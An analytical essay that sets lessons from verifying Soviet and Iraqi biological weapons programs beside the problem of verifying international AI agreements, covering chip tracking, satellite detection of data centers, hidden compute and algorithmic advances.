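Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a network of secret laboratories working on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. He also told the British that the work included genetically engineered germs. Biopreparat's former deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, went to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that his debriefings gave US officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat's activities.

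Western governments had suspected a program for years, and the defectors revealed its size and what it was working on. Wampler and Blanton judge that even the Reagan administration's accusations, which many scientists thought exaggerated, had understated the problem. Satellite photographs of a Biopreparat institute could not show that the people inside were working on plague.

Defectors can only describe what they had access to. Both men came from Biopreparat. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the defense ministry ran the larger and more important part of the program, which is still unknown to outsiders, at least in published work. High rank does not guarantee knowledge either. Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and he later said the military and the KGB had deceived him about it.

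### How inspectors caught Iraq with a shopping list

UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM, later called the biological program the most covert of Iraq's unconventional weapons programs. Before the Gulf War, US intelligence believed that Iraq was developing anthrax and botulinum toxin and might have made up to 1,000 liters of agent. After the war, Iraq told the inspectors that it had only ever run a small research program, in which ten employees produced ten papers.

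The inspectors found the flaw in this story by comparing purchases with needs. In 1988, an Iraqi import office bought almost 39,000 kilograms of growth medium. Iraq said it was for hospitals, which use small amounts to identify infections. But by Iraq's own figures its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. This gives:

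- 39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years of hospital supplies.
- 5 years × 200 kg a year = 1,000 kg that hospitals could use before the guarantee ran out, less than 3 percent of the purchase.
- About 22,000 kg was still in storage in Iraq, which left 17,000 kg missing, or another 85 years of supplies.

Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals buy it in packages of a kilogram or less, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. At the declared rate of use, even the smallest drum would have supplied all the country's hospitals for more than six weeks. The types Iraq bought in bulk were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum, and did not include those that hospitals use most.

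Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake. It said the missing 17 tons had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed them and all the records after the war. The inspectors noted that nobody had sent these hospitals replacements, although plenty of the same medium was still in storage. Iraq also had to admit that it had "recreated" the documents it offered as proof. Foreign records helped to test Iraq's account. In December 1994, the inspectors asked several governments about sales to Iraq, and JTA, a news agency, reports that Israel supplied copies of documents on 10 tons sold by a British company.

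Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal-feed factory, had expensive air filters that such a factory doesn't need. Its builders had worked in great secrecy, and Iraq had falsified the paperwork for one of its fermenters. Iraq had also bought a spray dryer that could produce particles of 1 to 10 micrometers, a size that suits a weapon but not the pesticide Iraq said the dryer was for.

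Iraq admitted to an offensive program on July 1, 1995, but denied having put any agent into weapons. It withdrew that denial in August, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the program. Iraq then declared 30,165 liters of agent, thirty times the upper figure in the prewar US estimate, and said it had put agent into bombs and missile warheads.

This detective work depended on unusual access. Iraq had lost a war and had to let foreign inspectors count its drums, and they still needed four years to get a confession. They also could not work out from the arithmetic how much agent Iraq had made or where it had gone. In a 1999 United Nations report, UNSCOM said it still could not reconcile what Iraq had produced with what it had destroyed, because it had no firm figures for either.

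### The mobile laboratories

The error of 2002 resulted partly from these earlier ones. The presidential WMD Commission's 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq describes how analysts who had underestimated Iraq before the Gulf War came to presume that it was hiding something.

Starting in January 2000, a foreign intelligence service passed on the claims of an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He said Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants, which inspectors would have trouble finding. The foreign service refused to let American officers question him, though one US official met him in May 2000 to check for signs of exposure to a biological agent, and was worried afterward that he might be an alcoholic. By September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had distributed almost 100 reports from him without trying to verify who he was or what he knew.

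Previous assessments had said Iraq could have biological weapons, but the October 2002 estimate said with "high confidence" that it did, mainly because of Curveball's reports. The estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile plants, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. The CIA and a foreign service had already judged one of them a fabricator, but his report got into the estimate because nobody had recalled it. Another withdrew his story in 2003. A senior CIA officer who had heard that Curveball might be a fabricator thought this was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other evidence.

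Some of the analysts' evidence contradicted him. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that the trailers supposedly used at one site, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites. When images of another site showed no mobile plant, they assumed that Iraq was hiding it. A CIA memorandum even cited years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the plants were well hidden.

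After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the team that searched for the weapons, questioned more than sixty people connected with Curveball's account, and none gave evidence of a mobile program. US forces captured two trailers, and Curveball said some of their parts resembled those he had described, but the group concluded the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

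Poor vetting was the main cause, as the commission says, but Curveball's story was also unusually hard to disprove. If he had described a secret reactor, analysts could have looked for its heat. A biological plant on a truck gives off nothing comparable, so analysts could take the lack of satellite evidence as consistent with his story. The inspectors in 1995 also relied on indirect evidence, but they could compare Iraq's answers with sellers' records and storerooms.

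### Skill as a limit

Many threat assessments assume that whoever has the germs and the equipment can make the weapon. Adalja (2015) calls this the standard narrative in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* and connects it to a US commission's 2008 prediction that an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. No mass-casualty biological attack followed.

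Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that such assessments leave out intangible factors, which limited large state programs as well as small ones, such as those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. One is *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down, such as recognizing when a batch in a fermenter is going wrong. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so a team can follow a published method and still fail. People who do different jobs also have to share their skills, and secrecy makes this harder, so she expects covert programs to suffer more than open ones. In her 2015 book of the same title, she concludes that such programs rarely achieve the expected results, however much a state invests.

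Someone who counted only Iraq's reactors and precursor chemicals would not have known how much its chemical weapons differed in quality. Iraq had the plants and ingredients for the nerve agents tabun and sarin, but neither agent reached more than 60 percent purity, and both spoiled in storage. Salt kept blocking the pipes during tabun production. Iraq's mustard agent, however, was still usable years later.

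The argument has limits. Iraq produced thousands of liters of biological agent and filled weapons with it, in a program that by its own account lasted less than five years. Its lack of skill may have made those weapons worse, but it did not prevent them. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also doubts Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's expectation that progress in biotechnology will leave most of the barriers in place. And counting skilled people instead of machines would not have prevented the mistake of 2002. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq still had trained scientists and some convertible equipment, with which it could have restarted a weapons program, but found no direct evidence of one after 1996.

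### Is AI closer to anthrax or to uranium?

AI development shares several features that hid biological weapons programs. Its civilian cover is even better than Biopreparat's, since most AI developers really are commercial firms. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more, as with a seed culture, so destroying the known copies does not prove that none remain. Developers test models on their own computers, where outsiders cannot observe the results.

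The main difference is hardware. Iraq could make anthrax in an animal-feed factory, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips and the electricity to run them. In this respect an AI program is more like the early diffusion plants that enriched uranium than the fermenters that grew biological agents, so an outsider has a better chance of working out how large it is.

The inspectors could compare Iraq's purchases of growth medium with what its hospitals needed, which was a small and steady amount. A purchase nearly 200 times as large had no innocent explanation. I doubt that comparing a country's chips with its civilian needs would work nearly as well, because civilian demand for AI has no such limit. A firm that buys more chips than it needs now may really expect more customers.

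A secret AI project could also be small compared with legitimate use of chips. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days on H100s (10,000 chips for 29 days). A country with a million H100s has 365 million chip-days a year, so the run would use less than a thousandth of that capacity. A run a hundred times larger would use about 8 percent. In Iraq, the excess was far larger than the legitimate use, but a secret training run could be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Counting chips would show what a country could train, but trackers would need access to the data centers or to people inside them to learn what it was training.

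Skill probably matters in AI too. A state that buys chips but lacks engineers who have run large training jobs may get poor models from them, and a chip count would then overstate its capability. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about secrecy, cutting researchers off from their colleagues would also hurt a hidden AI project. But less of the skill stays with the people in AI than in biology. Someone who steals an anthrax strain still has to learn how to dry it and load it into a warhead. A finished model contains most of what its developers achieved, and running it takes much less expertise than training it did.

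The comparison therefore depends on what a rival is trying to do. Training the world's best model requires an industrial base that outsiders can look for. But a rival that steals a good model and runs it for a few hundred users needs only a few ordinary servers, and finding them would be much more like finding a fermenter used for weapons in a country full of breweries.

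## Can outsiders find AI data centers and tell what they are used for?

The data center is the part of an AI program that most resembles a nuclear plant. It is a large building that uses a lot of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a 10-megawatt site fits in about 2,000 square meters, which is 5,000 watts per square meter. That is half the figure for the old gaseous diffusion plants and about 30 times that for a centrifuge plant. These figures support the comparison with the early enrichment plants, at least while the sites are big.

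### From the chip factory to the power line

Outsiders can start counting AI chips at the factory, because very few companies can make advanced ones. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that goes with them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes it feasible to follow every new chip from the factory to its data center. Without such tracking, analysts have to rely on sales estimates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a forecast that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, up from half a million the year before.

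MIRI's proposed agreement, drafted by Scher and colleagues, would also use the sales records of chip designers and of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. These records are most useful to a government with authority over the sellers. The United States can demand Nvidia's sales records, but it needs Chinese cooperation or a well-placed source to see Huawei's.

Satellites can then help show where the chips went. Scher and colleagues expect a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to have a large footprint, an electrical substation and a distinctive heat pattern. Power lines are another clue, since even publicly available images show the lines that feed aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much electricity as a large data center. An owner could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would be visible.

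The last step is to convert power into chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling add several hundred more. At a total of 1,300 watts per chip:

- 100,000 H100s × 1,300 watts = 130 megawatts.
- 10 megawatts ÷ 1,300 watts = about 7,700 H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 1,000 watts per H100, so the same 10-megawatt site would hold 10,000 of them. The analyst also has to know the type of chip, because newer ones do more work per watt, and whether the operator has filled the building. A substation shows how much power a site could draw, which may be far more than it draws in its first year.

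In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built, as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 megawatts. At full power it would give off almost four times as much heat as a reactor that makes ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year. It would hold about 730,000 chips if they were all H100s, or have the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s if its chips did twice as much work per watt. So an analyst who knows only the site's power use could misjudge its computing power by a factor of two, but would still know that the site is enormous.

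### What public trackers have found

Finding every site is harder than measuring a known one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. This is partly because Epoch looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources. Its researchers took candidates from public documents and earlier studies, then confirmed the details with permits, company papers and satellite images. They mostly used the images to check places they already had a reason to look at, much as US analysts went back to their pictures of Sverdlovsk because of press reports.

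Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose because no one is likely to have gathered all the missing chips in one place. Still, a million chips is a large gap for an accounting exercise. The uncertainty in South Africa's enrichment records came to about enough uranium for one bomb, while a million chips is 100 times the 10,000 H100s that could train a leading 2024 model in a month.

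### Why nobody has a good total for China

China's government publishes a national computing total, but it is hard to compare with other figures. In June 2024, a state-affiliated institute put the total at 246 exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 operations a second). The official target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, including 105 for AI. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) used open sources to count Chinese organizations' AI data centers and found more than 750 exaflops at those sites alone.

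Much of this gap disappears on closer inspection. Only about 350 of the 750 exaflops belonged to sites that were at least partly running, and some of that capacity was still only planned. The rest belonged to sites their owners had announced. The units may also differ. A chip can do about twice as many operations a second at 16-bit precision, which is common in AI, as at 32-bit. If the official AI target uses 32-bit operations, it equals 210 exaflops at 16 bits. Strider and SCSP often could not tell which precision a site's figure was based on. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, so 350 exaflops could mean 350,000 H100-equivalents or up to twice as many.

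The count also has weaknesses. Strider sells intelligence to companies and governments, and SCSP is a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI, so neither is a disinterested source. Their data stop in March 2025. They found 207 sites, while an analyst at a government-affiliated institute had counted more than 250 that were complete or under construction. Strider and SCSP searched mainly for places that Chinese sources call "intelligence computing centers" or "supercomputing centers", and a secret military site would presumably not be publicly described by either name.

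Smuggling makes the total even less certain. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but do not show how they got this range. At 1,300 watts each, a million H100s would need 1,300 megawatts, more than Colossus 2. A count based on power would include these chips, which are missing from official sales to China. Comparing the two counts could therefore expose large-scale smuggling, as comparing Iraq's purchases of growth medium with its hospitals' needs exposed the excess. But if the power estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the comparison would reveal only a very large discrepancy.

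Some of the computing power available to China is also outside the country. Two of the 207 sites are in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines, and a 2023 Chinese government plan calls for more computing facilities in countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure program. A Chinese company could also rent chips from a foreign cloud provider. Satellite images can't show who is renting a server. The provider may know, but a customer can sign up through a front company. Baker and colleagues warn that any state with large data centers could rent them to a party that wants to evade an agreement. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's would restrict cloud access for states that have not joined.

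### How small can a data center be before it blends in?

Cooling equipment makes a data center recognizable from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which normally serve much bigger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43 percent of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 H100s fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

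The table compares sites of different sizes. It assumes 1,300 watts per chip and the realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second that Wasil and colleagues give for an H100. The last column shows how long each site would take to reach MIRI's proposed cap on training.

| H100s at one site | Power | What else looks similar | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Aluminum smelters, large cryptocurrency mines | 7 hours |
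| 10,000 | 13 MW | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, university campuses | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Millions of mid-size businesses | 9 to 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They base this on one experiment, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish the size below which detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better than an independent researcher.

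False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough to check, and a program wrongly flags one in a thousand of them. Analysts would then have to investigate 1,000 flagged buildings to find one hidden data center. A program that catches every data center in a test may therefore still be a poor search tool.

Electricity records can narrow the search if the utility shares them, but many sites would still fit the pattern. A data center draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, puts the number of data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts between 335 and 1,325, with 70 percent confidence. The true number is probably higher because the estimate leaves out many Chinese sites and many that companies run for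 themselves. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts.

An analyst looking for a hidden data center can rule out the known ones, but this search would miss a secret project inside a known one. Baker and colleagues therefore treat hidden data centers and undeclared use of known ones as separate problems, and an inspector has to solve both. A state with a large AI industry may find undeclared use more attractive, since the building needs no disguise and its power use is expected.

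Concealment makes data centers harder to find, but how much harder is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders could not completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Concealment can also create new evidence. Baker and colleagues say that unusual construction generally costs more and involves more people, any of whom might talk. For example, only a few companies have experience building data centers underwater. Strider and SCSP could describe China's underwater data center, 30 meters below the surface off the coast of Hainan, because it is not a secret.

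How much these limits matter depends on what an agreement prohibits. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 total operations in a month. Two other proposals set the cap at 10^27, which would take 10,000 H100s about eight years to reach. Under that rule, a violator who wanted to finish sooner would need a site big enough to see. But as algorithms improve, a cap would have to be lowered to keep blocking the same capabilities. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden hardware to become unworkable before the other parts of an agreement do.

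MIRI's plan requires owners to put any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. The plan estimates that it will take ten days to find all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, 100 days to find those above 100, and two years to find the rest. Those estimates assume that owners have to report their chips and that inspectors can enter suspicious buildings. A foreign agency working alone would have neither advantage.

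*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centers. Its case is strongest for new chips, which come from a few factories. If governments tracked every new chip, only existing chips could be hidden, and that fixed stock would lose value as better chips appeared, whereas plutonium loses almost none of its value over the same period.

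### The same chips can do different jobs

A nuclear inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90 percent has good reason to suspect a weapon, because ordinary power reactors use fuel with a far lower share of uranium-235. No measurement of a chip provides comparable evidence of what it is used for. The same H100 can train a model in the morning, answer customers' questions in the afternoon and run researchers' experiments overnight, and the building looks the same throughout. Baker and colleagues call it "a large leap" to go from locating a data center to determining its use.

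The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which opened in southwest China in 2022, is a general-purpose AI center that also advertises services for the Chinese military, including drone development and the analysis of combat images. Strider and SCSP learned this from information about the center's services, whereas a satellite image would show only a data center.

Ownership is also a weak guide to what a data center is used for. Strider and SCSP checked 856 organizations connected with Chinese AI data centers, including parent companies, and found that 88 had ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under US restrictions. But they counted any registered supplier to the armed forces as having military ties, and such a company might sell the army office software. The check helps identify sites that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't show what those sites are used for.

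Outsiders can look for patterns in a site's power use, heat and network traffic. Power use is the most promising. In large training runs, thousands of chips work on one job and keep exchanging results, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. A chatbot's power draw depends more on when people use it. Measurements inside a data center might separate training from inference. Baker and colleagues consider such measurements useful but too coarse to verify rules against particular kinds of training. They may reveal that a company is training a model, but not whether the model is for tutoring children or finding software vulnerabilities.

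Modern training also includes a lot of inference. When developers train a model on problems with checkable answers, the model first has to produce answers, which is the same work it does for customers. Scher and Thiergart think that sorting chip activity by power use would be difficult if a government were trying to deceive the inspectors. They think it would be more promising if inspectors could examine the code for a while, record what each kind of job looks like on those particular chips, and use the records to recognize such jobs later.

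Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so an infrared image is mainly a less exact measure of its power use and adds little new information. It might show whether a site is running at all, as Bernstein's images suggested for the Portsmouth enrichment plant, but it would not show whether the site was training a model or handling a busy day of customer requests.

Network traffic would be more informative if outsiders could see it. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the most distinctive training traffic, which occurs when the chips share their adjustments to the model, stays on cables inside the data center. The traffic that crosses the outside network, such as data downloads and saved copies of the model, is modest and irregular. An owner can also disconnect the training computers from the internet.

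Inspectors with access could do much better. Scher and Thiergart favor limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely, but their connection to the outside would be just fast enough to carry a chatbot's answers. Such groups could serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Another idea is to attach monitoring devices to the chips. According to Baker and colleagues, precise checks might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. All of this requires the consent of the state that owns the data center. Because a determined violator could get around satellite images, Baker and colleagues rank them only as a supplement to stronger methods.

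An implausible explanation of how a company uses its computing can sometimes raise suspicion. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. But most secret AI projects would not need such an unlikely cover story. A company could claim to be training its next commercial model, and that might even be true of most of its chips.

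### Training spread over several sites

Developers can also train a single model across several data centers instead of one large one, which could make the sites harder to spot by satellite. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips might work together on a large training run. Twenty such clusters would have 100,000 chips in total. At 1,300 watts per chip, each site would draw only 6.5 megawatts, less than the level at which Clymer's program became reliable.

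Spreading the work across cities slows it down, because the chips have to exchange their results over long-distance connections, which are slower than the cables inside a building. It could also expose the project, because an intelligence agency may be watching the networks that carry this traffic. Encryption would hide the contents of the traffic but not necessarily its volume. Newer training methods reduce the amount of data that the sites have to exchange, which makes the project both faster and harder to detect.

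More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and electricity contracts. Baker and colleagues think inspectors checking suspicious buildings would struggle to find a project of this kind, but whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose it. Tracking chips from the seller onward, as inspectors tracked Iraq's growth medium, works equally well whether the chips end up in one building or twenty.

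### Where AI falls between uranium and anthrax

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare dual-use technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use and how deeply each technology is integrated into the economy.

Nuclear technology is fairly easy to monitor on both counts. Outsiders can distinguish weapon-grade uranium from reactor fuel if they can get a sample, and only a small number of plants handle either. The distinction isn't perfect, because the centrifuges in a civilian plant can also enrich uranium for weapons. Biological technology is harder to monitor because many ordinary industries use the same equipment, but an inspector could still take a sample from a tank and test it for anthrax.

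AI seems at least as difficult as biology on both variables. Companies use the same chips and often the same models for civilian and military work, so even an inspector who identified the model wouldn't know how its owner planned to use it. The economy also depends on these chips far more than Iraq's depended on fermenters. Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers drawing more than 0.1 megawatts. Research ties also cross the line between civilian and military work. Strider and SCSP found 28 owners, operators and suppliers of Chinese AI data centers that had done AI research with organizations in the United States, Japan or other allied countries since 2017. Eighteen of them had also worked with institutes affiliated with the Chinese military.

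Because military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use, inspectors need to look closely at what the chips are doing. But a commercial data center contains model weights, secret training methods and customers' private data, so its owner has good reasons to keep inspectors out. Baker and colleagues devote much of their paper to equipment that would let an inspector confirm compliance without seeing these secrets. Most of this equipment does not exist yet or has not passed serious security tests.

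AI is still easier to track than biology in one way that the two variables don't capture: its equipment is larger. Outsiders may therefore know roughly how much hardware a rival has but very little about how the rival uses it.

### Would a hidden project have enough chips to matter?

Outsiders may not need to find every hidden chip, because a secret project with only a tiny share of the world's computing power may fall too far behind to pose much danger. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, relies partly on this argument. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. One branch assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or one in every 400 of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

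A violator might divert more than that. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China ran a competent operation that began a year before the deal, and that the United States carried out the plan's policies well. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the number in the scenario. Part of the difference may be that the median doesn't take the risk of detection into account. Unambiguous evidence is also a demanding standard, and the United States could strongly suspect a project long before it had proof.

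In absolute terms, 500,000 H100-equivalents is a lot of computing power. At the realistic speed used above, they could perform the 10^25 operations of a leading 2024 training run in about 14 hours, and 10^27 operations in about two months. If they were all H100s, they would need 650 megawatts, two-thirds as much as Colossus 2. More efficient chips would need less power, and the project could divide them among many sites, but the total would still be far bigger than the 10,000-chip cluster that satellites can probably find.

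Whether a hidden project of this size would matter depends largely on what everyone else is doing. In *AI 2040*, governments let the open projects add computing power while restricting new algorithms, so the open projects can stay well ahead of a hidden one with a four-hundredth of the world's chips. MIRI's agreement would stop everyone at 10^24 operations. The hidden project would then have no stronger competitors to catch up with, and 500,000 H100s could pass the cap in less than an hour and a half. A hidden project's small share of the world's chips is therefore a good reason to doubt that it could overtake a visible industry that keeps growing, but it is much less reassuring under a halt.

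It also depends on compute being the main source of progress. The scenario restricts algorithmic research partly so that a covert project has fewer new ideas to copy. But the project's researchers could look for better methods themselves, and some of that work needs few chips.

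## Would outsiders notice an algorithmic advance?

An algorithmic advance lets a developer get more capability from the same compute. The best-known example is the transformer, a design for language models that researchers at Google published in 2017. Earlier models called LSTMs read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer compares the words of a passage directly with one another, so it keeps better track of what came earlier, and chips can process many words at once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at 2017 computing budgets, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as a transformer to predict text equally well.

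The invention produced nothing that outsiders could photograph, and Google's data centers looked the same afterward. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports that the team trained all its test models on one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. The advance consisted of code and the knowledge of the people who wrote it, and outsiders learned of it because Google published a paper.

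A bomb design is as invisible to outsiders as a better AI method, but it is useless without fissile material, and making that material can expose the program. The AI method needs hardware too, but a large developer can run it on hardware it already has. The developer can then do more with each chip, and an accurate count of its chips won't reveal the improvement.

The gas centrifuge is a closer nuclear parallel, because it cut the power needed for enrichment to about a fortieth. But states had to build the centrifuges, and the change took decades. If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a fortieth in about three years and four months, with no new equipment.

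### How much hardware does a new method need?

If inventing a method took a large cluster of chips, outsiders could at least watch the few places that have one. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, studied the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, two open models whose developers had described them in detail. He listed 36 innovations that the developers had used in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each one, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded the speed of the hardware where he could find it.

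Barnett then asked how many of the 36 a researcher could have developed under a cap on compute. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap on total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Eight H100s fit in one server and draw about 10 kilowatts, at the 1,300 watts per chip used earlier. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

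The table shows six of the methods. The last column is based on the same realistic speed as before, 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each H100.

| Method | Year | What it does | Operations in the published experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Compares words with one another directly | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Does the same calculation with less memory traffic | 6 × 10^20 | 2 days |
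| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balance model size against the amount of training data | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | Uses only part of the model for each word | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 years |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Compresses the model's working memory of a text | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains the model to predict several words ahead | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.8 years |

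The recent methods took far more compute than the older ones. Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that used a negligible amount. Of the eight methods in his catalog from 2024, seven would have taken eight H100s at least seven months. His figure of about half is also based on incomplete data, because he has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 methods. Thirteen of those used less than eight H100s and another used almost exactly eight, but most of the methods without hardware figures are among those that used the most compute. The share of recent methods that would fit on one server is probably well below half.

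Other gaps in the data make the true requirements hard to estimate. Barnett could count only published experiments, so he missed the failures and the later checks at larger scale. But researchers under a cap would economize, for example by stopping unpromising experiments sooner. He also left out methods that closed companies keep secret and methods for the later stages of training.

Even if the requirements keep growing, they may stay below what satellites can find. Barnett calculates that on current trends the median new method in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the size at which satellites can find most data centers. Methods for making thousands of chips work together do need many chips at once. The largest test of such a method in the catalog used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, but it was short, and a company could run it in a data center it already uses for other work.

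Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. He judges that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are data centers and chips, and it needs relatively few of them. Scher, who also works at MIRI, does not measure this difference.

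The history of weapons programs supports him, though. A researcher with a new idea and a rented server has to buy very little that outsiders could trace. By contrast, even a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for ten bombs a year draws thirty times as much power as the server, and Iraq's biological weapons program needed growth medium that inspectors could trace.

### Does a method have to prove itself at scale?

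Inventing a method may be easy to hide, but its inventors also have to find out whether it works in a large model. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most valuable methods need a lot of compute at this stage. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient.

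They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the gap between them widened as compute increased. At a low accuracy target the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute, and at a higher one 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the typical large training run of 2023, about 10^22 operations, they estimated these gains:

- From LSTMs to early transformers: 352 times.
- From a better balance between model size and data (the Chinchilla scaling laws): 3.7 times.
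- From everything else they included: 2.6 times.
- Together: 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, or about 3,400 times.

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total, measured by logarithms because the gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a developer without much compute would struggle to exploit such methods and to recognize them, since they may look unremarkable in small tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review with some small experiments that similarly concluded that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

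The transformer doesn't fit this view very well. It had the largest gain of all, yet its inventors developed it on one small machine, where it already beat the LSTM. They could tell it was good without scale, though they needed scale to learn how far its advantage would grow.

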